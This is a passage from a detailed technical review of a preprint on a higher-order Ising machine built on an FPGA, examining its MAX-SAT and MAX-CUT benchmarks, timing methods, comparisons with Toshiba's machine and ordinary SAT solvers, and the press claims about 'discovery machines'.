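If NeuroSA instead tried one randomly chosen spin per step, the comparison would be very uneven. In a full run on a 250-variable problem, each of its 1,315 spins would be tried about 76,000 times, while every spin in the higher-order machine would be tried 100 million times. The arbiter still allows only one flip per step, so the real advantage would be smaller than the difference in tries, but it could account for much of the tenfold gap. The code would show which procedure the team used.

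Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that steps are an arbitrary measure of time. They say it understates their machine's speed because the design skips the zeros in the connection matrix, which would save time. The saving is modest if NeuroSA also skips zeros, because the pairwise version of a 250-variable problem has only about 30% more connections.

Only the higher-order machine used coloring, so the fair comparison is between NeuroSA and the uncolored higher-order machine, which still performed clearly better. But NeuroSA could have used coloring too. Its 1,065 extra spins share no terms with one another, so they could all update in a single step. The original 250 spins could keep their color groups from the higher-order machine. A colored NeuroSA would therefore need at most one more color than the higher-order machine.

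#### A comparison with separate tuning

Hizzani and colleagues took more care with the pairwise solver, tuning it and a higher-order solver separately for 3-SAT. The pairwise solver worked best when it divided its spins into random groups and updated all the spins in a group at once, while the higher-order solver did best with single flips and a rule that made a flip more likely after a step without one.

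They also noticed that the pairwise solver sometimes passed through a solution without stopping. The original variables satisfied every clause, but the extra spins were in the wrong positions, so the energy was not at its minimum. Adding a circuit that checked the clauses directly made the pairwise solver much faster. The Washington University preprint does not describe how the team detected solutions in the NeuroSA runs. If the team relied on the energy, it would have missed some successes.

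Even with these improvements, the higher-order solver outperformed the pairwise one, by a margin that grew with problem size. Hizzani and colleagues ran 80 problems at each size and combined the step counts with circuit simulations of the two designs. Each higher-order step took 1.35 times as long as a pairwise step, but far fewer were needed. At 150 variables, the higher-order design reached a solution with 99% probability 48 times faster and with 1/72 of the energy.

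Those figures come from simulated circuits and a different search method, so they do not confirm the exact size of the Washington University result. But they make it unlikely that poor settings for NeuroSA explain the whole gap. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) also cites considerable gains from higher-order terms in electronic Ising machines, and describes efforts to build them into optical machines with nonlinear optics or interference.

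### Clauses with five and seven variables

The last processor test used one MAX-5SAT problem and one MAX-7SAT problem from the 2018 SAT Competition. The team ran the higher-order machine five times on each, for 100 million steps, and reports that it consistently satisfied over 99% of the clauses. A plot shows the individual results, but neither the text nor the supplement gives exact figures.

That number means very different things for the two problems, because longer clauses are easier to satisfy by chance. A clause with $k$ variables fails for only one of its $2^k$ combinations of values. The table includes the largest MAX-3SAT problems for comparison:

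| Variables per clause | Clauses | Satisfied by a random assignment, on average | Left unsatisfied by a random assignment | Most that "over 99%" allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,065 | 87.5% | 133 | 10 |
| 5 | 5,279 | 96.9% | 165 | 52 |
| 7 | 10,535 | 99.2% | 82 | 105 |

For MAX-5SAT, scoring above 99% means removing at least two-thirds of the unsatisfied clauses that a random assignment would leave. For MAX-7SAT, a score of 99% is below the random average. In a random problem of that size, about 99.5% of all assignments would score above 99%, so five random guesses would very probably all pass.

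The machine may well have done much better than that, and the exact scores would show whether it did. A count of unsatisfied clauses would be more informative than a percentage. It would also help to know whether the two problems have perfect solutions, which the preprint does not report.

Ahsan and colleagues say this test shows that their method can be extended to any order. The test does show that the machine can run on such problems, but it doesn't compare the machine with NeuroSA, which would have needed about a hundred times as many spins for the MAX-5SAT problem.

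The temperature schedule may also have limited the machine's performance. The team used the same temperatures for every clause length, but the energy penalty for breaking a clause doubles with each additional variable, from 8 for three variables to 32 for five and 128 for seven. With seven-variable clauses, the chance of accepting a flip that breaks one more clause falls to 0.13% after only about 560,000 steps instead of 10 million, so for more than 99% of the run the machine has very little ability to escape a trap.

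## How fast is the hardware version, and how was its speed measured?

On the team's FPGA, each step of the search takes one clock cycle, or 10 nanoseconds. On the largest MAX-3SAT problem in the chip tests, the search satisfied 97% of the clauses in a median of 0.34 microseconds and 99% in 0.89 microseconds. Both times include only the search's clock cycles, not the time needed to prepare random numbers and move data. On MAX-CUT, the chip matched the best known result for three networks. Ahsan and colleagues calculate times for those runs that are competitive with those of a Toshiba machine, but the calculation probably leaves out most of the time spent on failed runs.

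### The circuit

The team used an RFSoC 4x2 board, whose main chip combines an FPGA with a four-core Arm processor. The Python program that supplies the noisy thresholds runs on the Arm processor, and the FPGA carries out the search.

The chip runs the graph-coloring version of the search. A counter selects the next color group at each clock cycle, and any flips take effect at the next tick. With seven colors, each spin in G15 gets a chance to flip every 70 nanoseconds.

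The circuit needs no multipliers because it stores each product as a single bit, 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. If $b_k$ is the bit for term $k$, a spin's input is

$$S = 2\sum_k J_k b_k - \sum_k J_k,$$

where both sums run over the terms that contain the spin. A bit of 1 adds the weight to the first sum and a bit of 0 leaves it out. The second sum never changes, so the program can work it out in advance. In the earlier three-spin example, the terms containing $s_2$ have weights 1, −1 and 1 and products −1, +1 and −1. The bits are 0, 1 and 0, so $S$ is 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3, as before.

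The additions, comparisons and flips must all finish within one 10-nanosecond cycle. A spin with more terms needs a deeper tree of adders, so a larger problem might force the team to slow the clock. Ahsan and colleagues do not report how much of the chip their circuit filled, so it is hard to judge how large a problem would fit.

The circuit gets only one new threshold per cycle, so it reuses recent ones. It keeps them in a row of buffers and shifts them along by one place each cycle. The largest group in G15 has at least 115 spins, so each threshold passes through at least 115 buffers. One unusually permissive threshold can therefore allow a series of bad flips. The preprint states that the scheme does not lose the randomness, but reports no test of this.

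### Two definitions of time-to-solution

A search that relies on chance may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the length of a single run says little about its speed. For the MAX-CUT tests, the team used the definition that Goto, Endo and colleagues (2021), in *High-performance combinatorial optimization based on classical mechanics*, used for Toshiba's machine. Time-to-solution is the computing time needed for a 99% chance of finding the best known solution at least once:

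$$\text{TTS} = T\,\frac{\ln(0.01)}{\ln(1-P)},$$

where $T$ is the time one run takes and $P$ is its chance of success. The fraction is the number of runs after which the chance that all of them have failed, $(1-P)^k$, has dropped to 1%. If half of all runs succeed, it takes 6.6 runs. If one in ten succeeds, it takes 43.7, and if one in a hundred does, 458. When $P$ is above 0.99, time-to-solution is simply $T$.

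For MAX-SAT, Ahsan and colleagues instead let each run continue until it reached a target number of satisfied clauses, then reported the median time. They counted runs that never reached the target as having taken a very long time. They made this change because the formula can be misleading when longer runs don't help. On G15, for example, slowing the search tenfold made the calculated time about ten times longer.

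A median is a much easier standard to meet, because half of the runs take longer. A user who stopped every run at the median time and restarted would need 6.6 runs for a 99% chance of success. Goto and colleagues also measured the time to reach approximate solutions, which they call time-to-target, but they still used the 99% formula, so their figures are not directly comparable with the MAX-SAT medians.

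### MAX-CUT against NeuroSA and Toshiba's machine

The three test networks have 800 nodes each. G4 is random, G11 is a grid that wraps around at the edges and has weights of both +1 and −1, and G15 is the network from the coloring test. Ahsan and colleagues took the results for NeuroSA and Toshiba's machine from earlier publications:

| Network | Best known cut | NeuroSA | Toshiba | Washington University chip |
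|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | 11,646 | 11,641 in 540 s | 11,646 in 0.059 s | 11,646 in 0.03 s |
| G11 | 564 | 564 in 525 s | 564 in 0.020 s | 564 in 0.10 s |
| G15 | 3,050 | 3,049 in 480 s | 3,050 in 1.2 s | 3,050 in 0.17 s |

The FPGA is thousands of times faster than NeuroSA on MAX-CUT, but NeuroSA ran on an ordinary processor and on SpiNNaker2. MAX-CUT has only pairwise terms, so handling higher-order terms directly cannot explain the gap. Running NeuroSA on the same FPGA, with coloring, would be a better comparison.

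Toshiba's machine is a closer match because it also runs on a single FPGA. Its method, simulated bifurcation, treats each spin as a particle moving along a line between walls at −1 and +1. The particles start near the middle, and the program gradually changes the forces on them until each particle ends up at a wall, which gives the value of its spin. All the particles can move at the same time, even when every spin is linked to every other. Goto and colleagues ran the machine on such a problem with 2,000 spins, where coloring would not help.

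Both teams tuned their machines for each network. Goto and colleagues tried five step sizes and kept the best, while Ahsan and colleagues tried three cooling speeds. Neither counted the time spent on tuning.

#### The cost of a failed run

The reported times for the Washington University chip don't fit the stated length of its runs. At the fastest cooling speed, which gave the best result on all three networks, a run lasts up to a million cycles, or 10 milliseconds. On G4, 11.3% of runs succeeded, so the formula gives 38.4 runs. At 10 milliseconds each, those would take 0.38 seconds, but the reported time is 0.03 seconds, which would imply a $T$ of about 0.8 milliseconds.

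$T$ is probably the median time at which the successful runs found the best cut. The chip stops as soon as it reaches the target, so a successful run can end early. A result on G11 supports this reading. At the slowest speed, 99.8% of runs succeeded, so time-to-solution should equal $T$. The preprint gives a time-to-solution of 0.135 seconds, although a full run at that speed takes one second.

But a failed run doesn't stop early, and at the fastest speed about nine runs in ten failed. In Toshiba's tests, by contrast, every run lasts for a preset number of steps, and the formula counts the full time of each. The table shows the chip's times recalculated in two ways. The "early cutoff" column gives the times if the user stops every run at the implied $T$, which would keep about half of the successes. The "full runs" column counts 10 milliseconds for each run.

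| Network | As reported | Early cutoff | Full runs | Toshiba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | 0.03 s | 0.06 s | 0.38 s | 0.059 s |
| G11 | 0.10 s | 0.20 s | 0.59 s | 0.020 s |
| G15 | 0.17 s | 0.34 s | 0.85 s | 1.2 s |

With the early cutoff, the two machines tie on G4, Toshiba's is ten times faster on G11, and the Washington University chip is 3.5 times faster on G15. With full runs, the Washington University chip is only slightly faster on G15. A user with a new problem would not know the best cut in advance, so they could not stop a run when it reached that cut, and they would have trouble choosing the right cutoff.

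### MAX-3SAT in under a microsecond

For the first MAX-3SAT test on the chip, the team used one satisfiable problem at each of four sizes, from 50 to 250 variables. Each run lasted 32,000 cycles, or 320 microseconds. The team ran every problem 100 times at each of eight cooling speeds, which doubled from one to the next.

Slower cooling gave better and more consistent results at every size. With the slowest settings, the chance of accepting a flip that breaks one more clause falls below 1% after about 11,300 cycles, or a third of the run. With the fastest, that happens after 88 cycles, and the search has very little ability to escape a trap for the rest of the run.

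Next, the team measured how long the chip took to satisfy 97% and 99% of the clauses. The times grew almost in proportion as the cooling slowed, which makes sense if the search reaches a given quality at about the same temperature however long it takes to cool. The shortest times for the 250-variable problem, which has 1,065 clauses, were:

| Target | Most clauses left unsatisfied | Median time | Clock cycles | Time for a 99% chance, with restarts |
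|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 31 | 0.34 µs | 34 | 2.3 µs |
| 99% | 10 | 0.89 µs | 89 | 5.9 µs |

The last column multiplies the median by 6.6 and assumes that restarting takes no time. A random assignment leaves about 133 clauses unsatisfied, so removing about a hundred of them in 34 cycles is impressive. If the problem needed ten colors, each spin would have had only three or four chances to flip in that time.

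Cooling was ten times faster in the 97% test than in the 99% test, although the preprint describes both schedules as the fastest. At the faster rate, the chance of breaking a clause drops below 1% after about 11 cycles, so for most of the 34 cycles the chip did little more than accept improvements and sideways moves. A simple downhill search on the same hardware might do nearly as well, and running one would show how much annealing contributes to the 97% result.

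Ahsan and colleagues don't report how long the chip takes to satisfy every clause. This is the hardest part of the task, and the part where the higher-order machine most clearly beat NeuroSA in the processor tests. The sub-microsecond figures are for finding a good approximate solution to one problem, which may be enough for some applications.

### Problems with no perfect solution

The team also ran the chip on 28 problems that have no assignment satisfying every clause, four at each of seven sizes. Ahsan and colleagues included them because many solvers based on local search do worse on such problems. They ran each one ten times with slower cooling and kept the best result:

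| Variables | Clauses | Clauses left unsatisfied in the four problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 430 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 125 | 538 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 150 | 645 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 175 | 753 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 200 | 860 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| 225 | 960 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 250 | 1,065 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

At least one clause must fail in each problem, so the 20 results with a single unsatisfied clause are optimal. The other eight may be optimal too, or the search may have missed a better assignment. An exact solver could determine which.

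This is some of the best evidence for the quality of the chip's solutions, since it covers more problems than the other chip tests and the optimum is known for most of them. It doesn't show how fast or reliable the chip is, because Ahsan and colleagues write only that the chip found ground states "in a short time", without giving the times or saying how many of the ten runs succeeded.

### The 2,500-fold speedup

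Ahsan and colleagues report that the chip was 2,500 to 3,000 times faster on the MAX-3SAT targets than an Intel Core Ultra 9 185H, a laptop processor. The processor ran a Python version of the same search with the same 16-bit noise.

Since a step takes 10 nanoseconds on the FPGA, the speedup implies that the Python program took 25 to 30 microseconds per step, which is slow for the work involved. The 250-variable problem has at most 9,835 connections between spins and products, so with ten colors a step would involve about a thousand additions. A compiled program that skipped the zeros could probably do them in about a microsecond. By this rough estimate, the FPGA's speedup over such a program would be closer to 100 than to 3,000.

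The speedup therefore compares two versions of the team's own method, one of them written in a language that programmers rarely choose for speed. It does not show how the chip would compare with dedicated SAT solvers, which use different methods and highly optimized code.

The two timings also may not cover the same work. The FPGA time excludes noise generation, but the preprint does not specify whether the Python time does too. If the Python time includes it, part of the measured speedup comes from this difference.

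### What the timing leaves out

Ahsan and colleagues timed the FPGA by counting clock cycles from the start of the search until it reached the target, then multiplying by 10 nanoseconds. This is a good measure of the search circuit, but they note that it excludes the delay in starting data transfers and the time the Arm processor spends generating noise.

For the shortest runs, moving the data would take longer than the search. The 250-variable problem can have up to 4,510 products, and the link to the FPGA carries 32 bits at a time. Reading out the final products would need 141 transfers, or at least 1.4 microseconds at one per cycle. That is four times as long as the 34-cycle search, and loading the starting values would take about the same time as the readout.

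For longer runs, generating the noise is the bigger concern. A search of 100 million steps takes one second on the FPGA and uses 100 million thresholds, or 200 megabytes of data. Software on a small Arm processor would have trouble generating them that quickly. A noise generator on the FPGA would avoid the problem, but it would use more space and power than the current design.

Setting up a new problem could take longer still. The preprint does not state whether the connections between spins and products are loaded as data or built into the circuit. If they are built in, the design software must generate a new circuit for each problem, which can take minutes or hours.

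An end-to-end measurement would start when the user submits a problem and stop when the solution comes back. Other groups have included at least some of the time spent outside the calculation. *Distance-based clustering using QUBO formulations*, which also uses simulated bifurcation on an FPGA, reports an execution time that includes both the calculation and the communication between the processor and the FPGA.

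Ahsan and colleagues do not report an energy measurement either, although they list energy among the advantages that other neuromorphic Ising machines have shown. Speed does not reliably predict energy use. *An Ising Hamiltonian Solver using Stochastic Phase-Transition Nano-Oscillators* (2020) compares several machines on 100-node MAX-CUT problems. One takes 25 microseconds and uses 400 nanojoules, while another takes 30 microseconds and uses only 77. A useful energy figure for the Washington University machine would have to include the Arm processor, which generates the noise.

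### Checking the results

The team offers its MATLAB, Python and Verilog code on request, and the lab's GitHub account now has a public repository called NeuroSA-HO. Anyone with the Python benchmark code could rerun the MAX-3SAT comparison on an ordinary computer. They could also check the sign of the noisy threshold, whether NeuroSA tested all its spins at each step, and how the team calculated $T$ for the MAX-CUT runs.

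With the Verilog code that describes the FPGA circuit, others could confirm the cycle counts in a simulator without buying the board. They would need the board to measure energy use or end-to-end time.

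## How does it compare with other Ising machines and with ordinary solvers?

The Washington University machine's solutions to SATLIB's 250-variable problems are very good for an Ising machine. Its speed is hard to rank, because most other Ising machines ran different problems and some exist only in simulation. Ordinary satisfiability programs are harder to beat, since they usually solve 250-variable problems of this kind in well under a second. Ahsan and colleagues did not compare their machine with these programs.

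### Earlier higher-order machines

In 2023, Bybee and colleagues reported the first Ising machine to satisfy every clause in 250-variable SATLIB problems. They simulated a network of electronic oscillators, each of which settles into one of two opposite phases that stand for +1 and −1. Each clause links its three oscillators directly. On the larger problems, this network satisfied about 0.75% more of the clauses (about eight of 1,065) than a version with only pairwise links. Adding more spins to the pairwise version and increasing its penalty did not close the gap.

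The Washington University machine was not the first to reach perfect solutions at this size, but it reached them in nearly every run. *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines from Optimization to Generative AI* notes that annealing's convergence theorem does not cover oscillators or many other machines that rely on their own physical dynamics, although some of them work well with 100,000 spins. The theorem did not cover the Washington University runs either.

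The probabilistic-bit (p-bit) machine is a closer relative. Each p-bit repeatedly picks a new value at random, with odds that depend on its neighbors and the temperature $T$. It makes a move that raises the energy by $\Delta E$ with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta E/T})$, which is almost the same as the usual annealing rule when $\Delta E$ is much larger than $T$. In *All-to-all reconfigurability with sparse and higher-order Ising machines*, Nikhar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) put p-bits on a single FPGA and tested them on XOR-SAT problems of the same type as the Washington University team's ten-variable example.

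Nikhar and colleagues used parallel tempering instead of gradual cooling, and report advantages over machines from D-Wave, Toshiba and Fujitsu. In parallel tempering, several copies of the problem run at once, each at its own temperature, and copies at neighboring temperatures sometimes swap settings. If the hotter copy has the lower energy, the two always swap, so the colder copy can leave a trap without passing through higher-energy settings. Tempering might also help on problems like G15, where slower cooling barely improved the Washington University chip's results. But according to *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines*, tempering's advantage over many independent annealing runs can be modest.

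Nikhar and colleagues also tested the benefit of higher-order terms. On hard problems, time-to-solution often grows roughly as $Ae^{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is the number of variables and $\alpha$ sets how fast the time grows. Higher-order terms reduced $A$ but did not change $\alpha$. If the time doubled with every ten added variables, a tenfold cut in $A$ would allow only about 33 more variables to be handled in the same time.

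By contrast, the advantage of Hizzani and colleagues' memristor design over its pairwise version grew as 3-SAT problems got larger. The benefit may depend on the type of problem. The Washington University tests can't show which pattern the university's machine follows, because many of NeuroSA's runs hit the step limit on all but the smallest problems.

### Machines from 2025 and 2026

Several groups are trying to build many-body interactions into chips. *Towards higher order oscillatory Ising machines* (Prova, Cilasun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to add them to oscillator chips made with standard manufacturing methods. They report up to four times lower time-to-solution with no loss of accuracy. *SKI SAT A CMOS Compatible Hardware for Solving SAT Problems* proposes a circuit that supports terms of any order and uses binary couplings, so it does not need precise weights.

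Garg and Salahuddin (2025), in *Efficient optimization accelerator framework for multi-state spin Ising problems*, replace the pairwise energy with logic functions. Their test problem, graph coloring, shows why this can help. The machine by Iftakher and colleagues used 30 spins to color ten nodes with three colors, one spin for each combination of node and color. Those spins have about a billion settings, but only 59,049 of them give each node exactly one color. The rest give some node no color or several. Garg and Salahuddin report accuracy similar to that of leading heuristics and machine-learning methods, and they built a 1,024-neuron version on an FPGA.

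Other groups are trying to handle larger problems. In *Accelerating Distributed Digital Ising Machines*, Wu, Alswaidan and colleagues (2026) spread a pairwise problem over four custom chips. The chips exchange the values of spins near their borders while they update the spins further inside, so communication adds almost no time. Together they gave each of 27,648 spins a chance to flip in 0.985 microseconds, 22.1 times faster than an Nvidia H200 graphics processor (GPU) on the same network. Each attempted flip used 4.81 picojoules.

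Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Ising Machines with Cluster Mean-Field Theory*, reduce communication by approximating. They divide the network into clusters, and each cluster's calculation uses only the recent average of the spins across its border. The averages stay fixed for many updates before the clusters exchange new ones. They also move the borders during the run, so that most interactions spend part of it inside a cluster, where they are calculated exactly.

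The approximation makes each sweep less effective. In a 512-spin test, the reported rates of improvement imply that reducing the remaining excess energy tenfold takes about 600 times as many sweeps with the whole network, but about 100,000 times as many with four clusters. At very large sizes, faster sweeps can outweigh this. With about four million spins, the method running on four GPUs reached similar energies up to 15 times faster than one GPU running the full network. The speedup can exceed fourfold because each GPU handles only a quarter of the network, which avoids the memory bottleneck that slows the full one.

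Physical machines range from tiny prototypes, such as Iftakher and colleagues' machine, to large machines that are only projected. *A 2048-spin bulk acoustic wave Ising machine for number partitioning and Sudoku* (Vadde, Ovcharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabletop machine that uses wave packets traveling through a solid as spins. It can couple every pair of its 2,048 spins and finds approximate MAX-CUT solutions in 341 milliseconds.

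*BEOL Ferroelectric Compute-in-Memory Ising Machine for Simulated Bifurcation* (Qian, Vardar and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 175.9 times over a GPU on MAX-CUT problems with up to 100,000 nodes. Those figures come from a model based on measurements of a chip with 8,192 memory cells, while the couplings of a 100,000-node problem would fill at least 10 billion. Part of the speedup comes from a better starting point for the search, which cuts the number of steps by up to 80% and could also be used on a GPU.

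### Which figures can be compared?

| Machine | Test | Hardware | Overlap with the Washington University tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybee and colleagues | 250-variable MAX-3SAT | Simulation | Same problem collection, so solution quality is comparable |
| Nikhar and colleagues | XOR-SAT | One FPGA | Same problem type, but the Washington University example has only ten variables |
| Hizzani and colleagues | 150-variable 3-SAT | Simulated circuits | Similar problems, but different measures of time |
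| Garg and Salahuddin | Graph coloring | One FPGA | None |
| Wu and colleagues | 27,648 spins in pairs | Four custom chips | Updates per second |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 4 million spins in pairs | Four GPUs | None |
| Iftakher and colleagues | 24-node MAX-CUT | Laboratory prototype | Same problem type, but far smaller |
| Vadde and colleagues | MAX-CUT on a 2,048-spin machine | Tabletop machine | Same problem type, but approximate solutions |
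| Qian and colleagues | 100,000-node MAX-CUT | Model of a larger chip | Same problem type, but larger networks |

Toshiba's machine, covered in the previous section, provides the best speed comparison because it ran the same three MAX-CUT networks on similar hardware.

Attempted flips per second give a rough comparison with Wu and colleagues' chips. On G15, the Washington University FPGA attempts to flip 800 spins in 70 nanoseconds, or about 11 billion attempts per second. The four custom chips together make 28 billion. That is a good result for a single FPGA, but the problem it ran was 35 times smaller, and neither figure measures how many attempts a good solution takes.

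### Solvers that prove and solvers that search

Ordinary satisfiability programs, called SAT solvers, come in two kinds. Given enough time, a complete solver will either find a solution or prove that none exists. Most modern complete solvers choose a value for one variable, work out which other values must follow, and continue until they finish or reach a contradiction. After a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that rules out the combination of values responsible, then backs up. If it eventually rules out every combination, there is no solution.

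An incomplete solver only searches for a solution. WalkSAT, a classic example, picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables. When only one clause is still unsatisfied, WalkSAT has just three variables to choose from. The Washington University machine considers all 250 variables, although it can test many of them at once.

Ising machines are incomplete solvers too. Efe, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Limits of Ising Machines for Circuit-Derived SAT* that these machines cannot certify that a problem has no solution. An engineer needs this certificate to prove that a chip design has no bug of a certain kind, because a solution may exist even if an Ising machine doesn't find one.

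The same distinction applies to MAX-SAT. An exact solver might first check whether all the clauses can be satisfied together, then whether all but one can, and so on. The Washington University chip left two clauses unsatisfied in eight test problems, and for those the open question is whether all but one can be satisfied.

#### How hard are the test problems?

SATLIB's 250-variable problems are more than two decades old and small for current software. Complete solvers and good local-search programs usually solve them in a fraction of a second on one processor core. The yearly SAT Competition gives solvers up to 5,000 seconds per problem, and some of its problems, from areas such as hardware and software verification, have millions of variables. The 2018 competition problems in the preprint are random and much smaller, with 250 and 120 variables.

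The team has not published how long the chip takes to satisfy every clause, but the processor tests allow a rough estimate. NeuroSA's successful runs took at most 100 million steps, and the higher-order machine needed about a tenth as many, so it probably took up to 10 million. The FPGA would take up to a tenth of a second to run that many. Faster cooling might shorten that time, and the chip's less precise noise might lengthen it. An ordinary solver takes roughly as long, so the chip shows no sign of a large speed advantage on these problems. A direct test would be easy, since the problems and many of the solvers are free.

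#### Problems with structure

Random problems may also flatter Ising machines. Practical problems often contain facts and tight rules that a complete solver can use immediately. Suppose one condition requires $a$ to be false and another requires "$a$ or $b$". A complete solver sets $a$ to false, then $b$ to true, with no search at all. An Ising machine turns each condition into a penalty. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the total is

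$$a + (1-a)(1-b) = 1 - b + ab.$$

The lowest energy is still at $a=0$, $b=1$. But the term that pushed $a$ toward 0 has canceled out, so while $b$ is 0, changing $a$ makes no difference to the energy. (Efe and colleagues go further and suggest that a machine could take $a=1$ for a solution. With equal penalties it could not, because the energy there is always 1.)

Efe and colleagues tested the effect on Ising chips with 45 oscillators each. The problems, which came from multiplication circuits, were to find two primes given their product. They compared the chips with two complete solvers, Glucose and MiniSat, on 7-bit numbers. On the original problems, the best solver was 434 times faster than the chips. The team then simplified the problems with ordinary software, which removed known values and merged variables that had to be equal or opposite. This cut the solver's lead to about 12 times.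 A further step, in which the software tried values for some variables, cut it to 2.8 times.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the software had already reduced the average problem from 76 variables to 8, which have only 256 possible settings. The chip's time also excludes this simplification. Even so, the same steps changed the ordinary solvers' times by less than a factor of three and the chips' by more than 150, so an Ising machine's speed depends heavily on how a problem is prepared for it.

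Some of this handicap comes from size. *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-Based Ising Chips* (2026) describes a similar 45-spin chip, which needs 990 couplers to connect every pair of spins. The pairwise version of a 250-variable SATLIB problem would need 863,955, so such chips have to solve large problems in pieces, and a wrong value in one piece can cause errors in the next. The Washington University FPGA holds the whole problem and needs no extra spins. But it still turns every rule into a penalty, and Ahsan and colleagues tested it only on random satisfiability problems.

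A second experiment suggests that tight rules hurt performance even on random problems. Efe and colleagues used 100-variable SATLIB problems in which between 10% and 90% of the variables have the same value in every solution. The chips succeeded less often as the share of these variables rose, and so did an ordinary program working on the same pairwise form. Running these problems on the Washington University machine would show whether keeping the clauses whole helps.

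### Is special hardware worth building?

Lower energy use is one of the better arguments for it. On the factoring problems before simplification, Efe and colleagues' chips used 4.8 times less energy than the best ordinary solver, although they were 434 times slower. After the last simplification step, they used about 100 times less energy. Those figures count only the chip, which draws 24 milliwatts. If the computer controlling it drew 1 watt during the run, the total would be about 43 times higher. The ordinary solver would then use less energy on the original problems, and the chip's best advantage would shrink to about 2.4 times. Wu and colleagues' custom chips used about a thousandth of the GPU's energy per attempted flip, but that is not the energy needed to reach a solution.

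Dedicated hardware has a better chance of competing with ordinary solvers when similar problems arrive continually. For example, a wireless receiver with several antennas has to separate overlapping signals repeatedly, and *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines* describes several machines tested on this task. Wu and colleagues note that a family of related problems can share one layout on the hardware, so the layout doesn't have to be prepared anew for each one. The Washington University design could benefit in the same way if only the weights changed and the connections between variables stayed the same, since it could then reuse the coloring.

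The chip's computation accounts for only part of the total running time. *Influence maximization under the linear threshold model on a CMOS Ising solver* reports a core time of 164 microseconds for a 46-spin oscillator chip, but about 400 microseconds for the whole call from a Python program, so even an infinitely fast core would make the call only about 1.7 times faster.

The case against special hardware is that general-purpose computers keep getting better at solving the same problems. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no new chip. Wu and colleagues sped up GPUs by up to 4.2 times by storing numbers at a better-chosen precision, and cut time-to-solution by a factor of up to 3.16 by updating spins with slightly outdated values of their neighbors. On XOR-SAT, Nikhar and colleagues acknowledge that their FPGA is still slightly slower than the best greedy algorithms on GPUs.

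*A detailed algorithmic study on a reuse-aware, near memory, all-digital Ising machine* proposes turning an ordinary processor's cache into an Ising machine when a program needs one. This would take up 0.3% of the processor's area. The paper reports up to 300 times the performance of an earlier oscillator-based design.

The same study lists typical sizes for practical problems. Asset allocation involves 100 to 1,000 assets, which is close to the 250 variables and 800 nodes in the Washington University tests. Route planning can involve up to 30,000 cities, and image segmentation up to a million pixels. A company with one of these larger problems would need a much bigger machine or a way to split the work. If its problem were smaller, it would first want to know how long its existing software takes.

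## Do the tests support what was said about discovery machines?

The tests show that the machine finds very good solutions to standard benchmark problems. They include none of the practical uses that the two institutions name, such as supply chains and protein folding, and the test problems are far smaller than those WashU describes.

### Inference, learning and discovery

WashU divides AI machines into three kinds and illustrates them with a Rubik's Cube. An inference machine, such as ChatGPT, can give instructions for solving the cube because its training covered the steps. A learning machine works out the steps without that training. A discovery machine finds the fastest solution.

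This is not a standard classification. Engineers normally use "learning" and "inference" for two stages of one system, training a model and then using it. Most researchers would call the third kind optimization or search, and Ahsan and colleagues call their own machine an Ising machine.

The cube also shows that discovery in this sense doesn't need a new kind of computer. In 2010, a team used ordinary computers and about 35 years of processor time to prove that any of the cube's roughly 43 quintillion positions can be solved in 20 moves or fewer.

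### The claims and the tests

Chakrabartty says in the announcement that the machines reliably produce state-of-the-art solutions in competitive times. The benchmarks largely support the claim about quality, although the chip rarely matched the record on G15. The benchmarks do not compare the chip's speed with that of the best ordinary solvers.

WashU also asks readers to imagine a machine that finds the best solution "even with trillions of factors", and describes the research as a recipe for building one. If "factors" means combinations, this is a modest claim, because 40 spins have more than a trillion settings. If it means variables, the largest tests, with 800 spins, were more than a billion times too small. If it means interaction terms, the seven-variable satisfiability problem had at most about a million, which is still a million times too few.

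No comparable machine has close to a trillion variables. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, 2026) describes a network of FPGAs that holds a million variables and makes over a trillion flips per second. Adding more chips isn't enough by itself, because each FPGA needs up-to-date values from its neighbors. Camsari found that when the chips exchange values too rarely, the energy falls more slowly than it would on a single large machine.

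"It's general enough you can apply it to any complex problem," Chakrabartty says of the design. This is close to true in principle for problems in NP, which all have an Ising version. But Mohseni and colleagues say only that the size of the Ising version grows as some power of the original problem's size, so it can still be too big for any existing machine. Other complex problems, such as planning against an opponent who responds to every move, probably fall outside NP.

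WashU's announcement lists supply chains, city traffic and chemical compounds as applications, and IISc's lists logistics, chip routing, cryptography and protein folding. The preprint reports no tests of any of these. The closest to a practical application is in an earlier paper it cites, where three of the same researchers used XOR-SAT to decode error-correcting codes.

Protein folding has caused the most confusion. IISc's picture caption gives it as an example of a problem the machine could help with, and describes a search that moves from an unfolded chain through intermediate shapes to the most stable one. Boing Boing's *Scientists built a machine to solve what AI can't* (2026) reports this search as an experiment the researchers ran. Unless the journal version added such an experiment, that claim probably comes from misreading the caption.

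WashU also describes the machine's parts differently from the preprint. It says an autoencoder compresses large streams of data and repeats the process until its predictions are accurate, but the actual network makes no predictions. WashU says that the annealer lets the machine "tunnel" directly to the best solution and that simulated annealing is a way to do quantum computing, but the machine's search is neither direct nor quantum. The picture caption calls discovery machines supercomputers, but the tests ran on ordinary processors and a single FPGA board.

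IISc's description is more careful. It promises "near-optimal" solutions from fast searches and correctly calls the guarantee asymptotic.

### Turning a delivery route into spins

A simple supply-chain problem is to find the shortest round trip through $n$ stops. The usual Ising version has a variable $x_{ip}$ for each stop $i$ and each position $p$ in the route. It is 1 if the truck visits stop $i$ at position $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $(1+s)/2$ converts a spin $s$ into such a variable. The energy is

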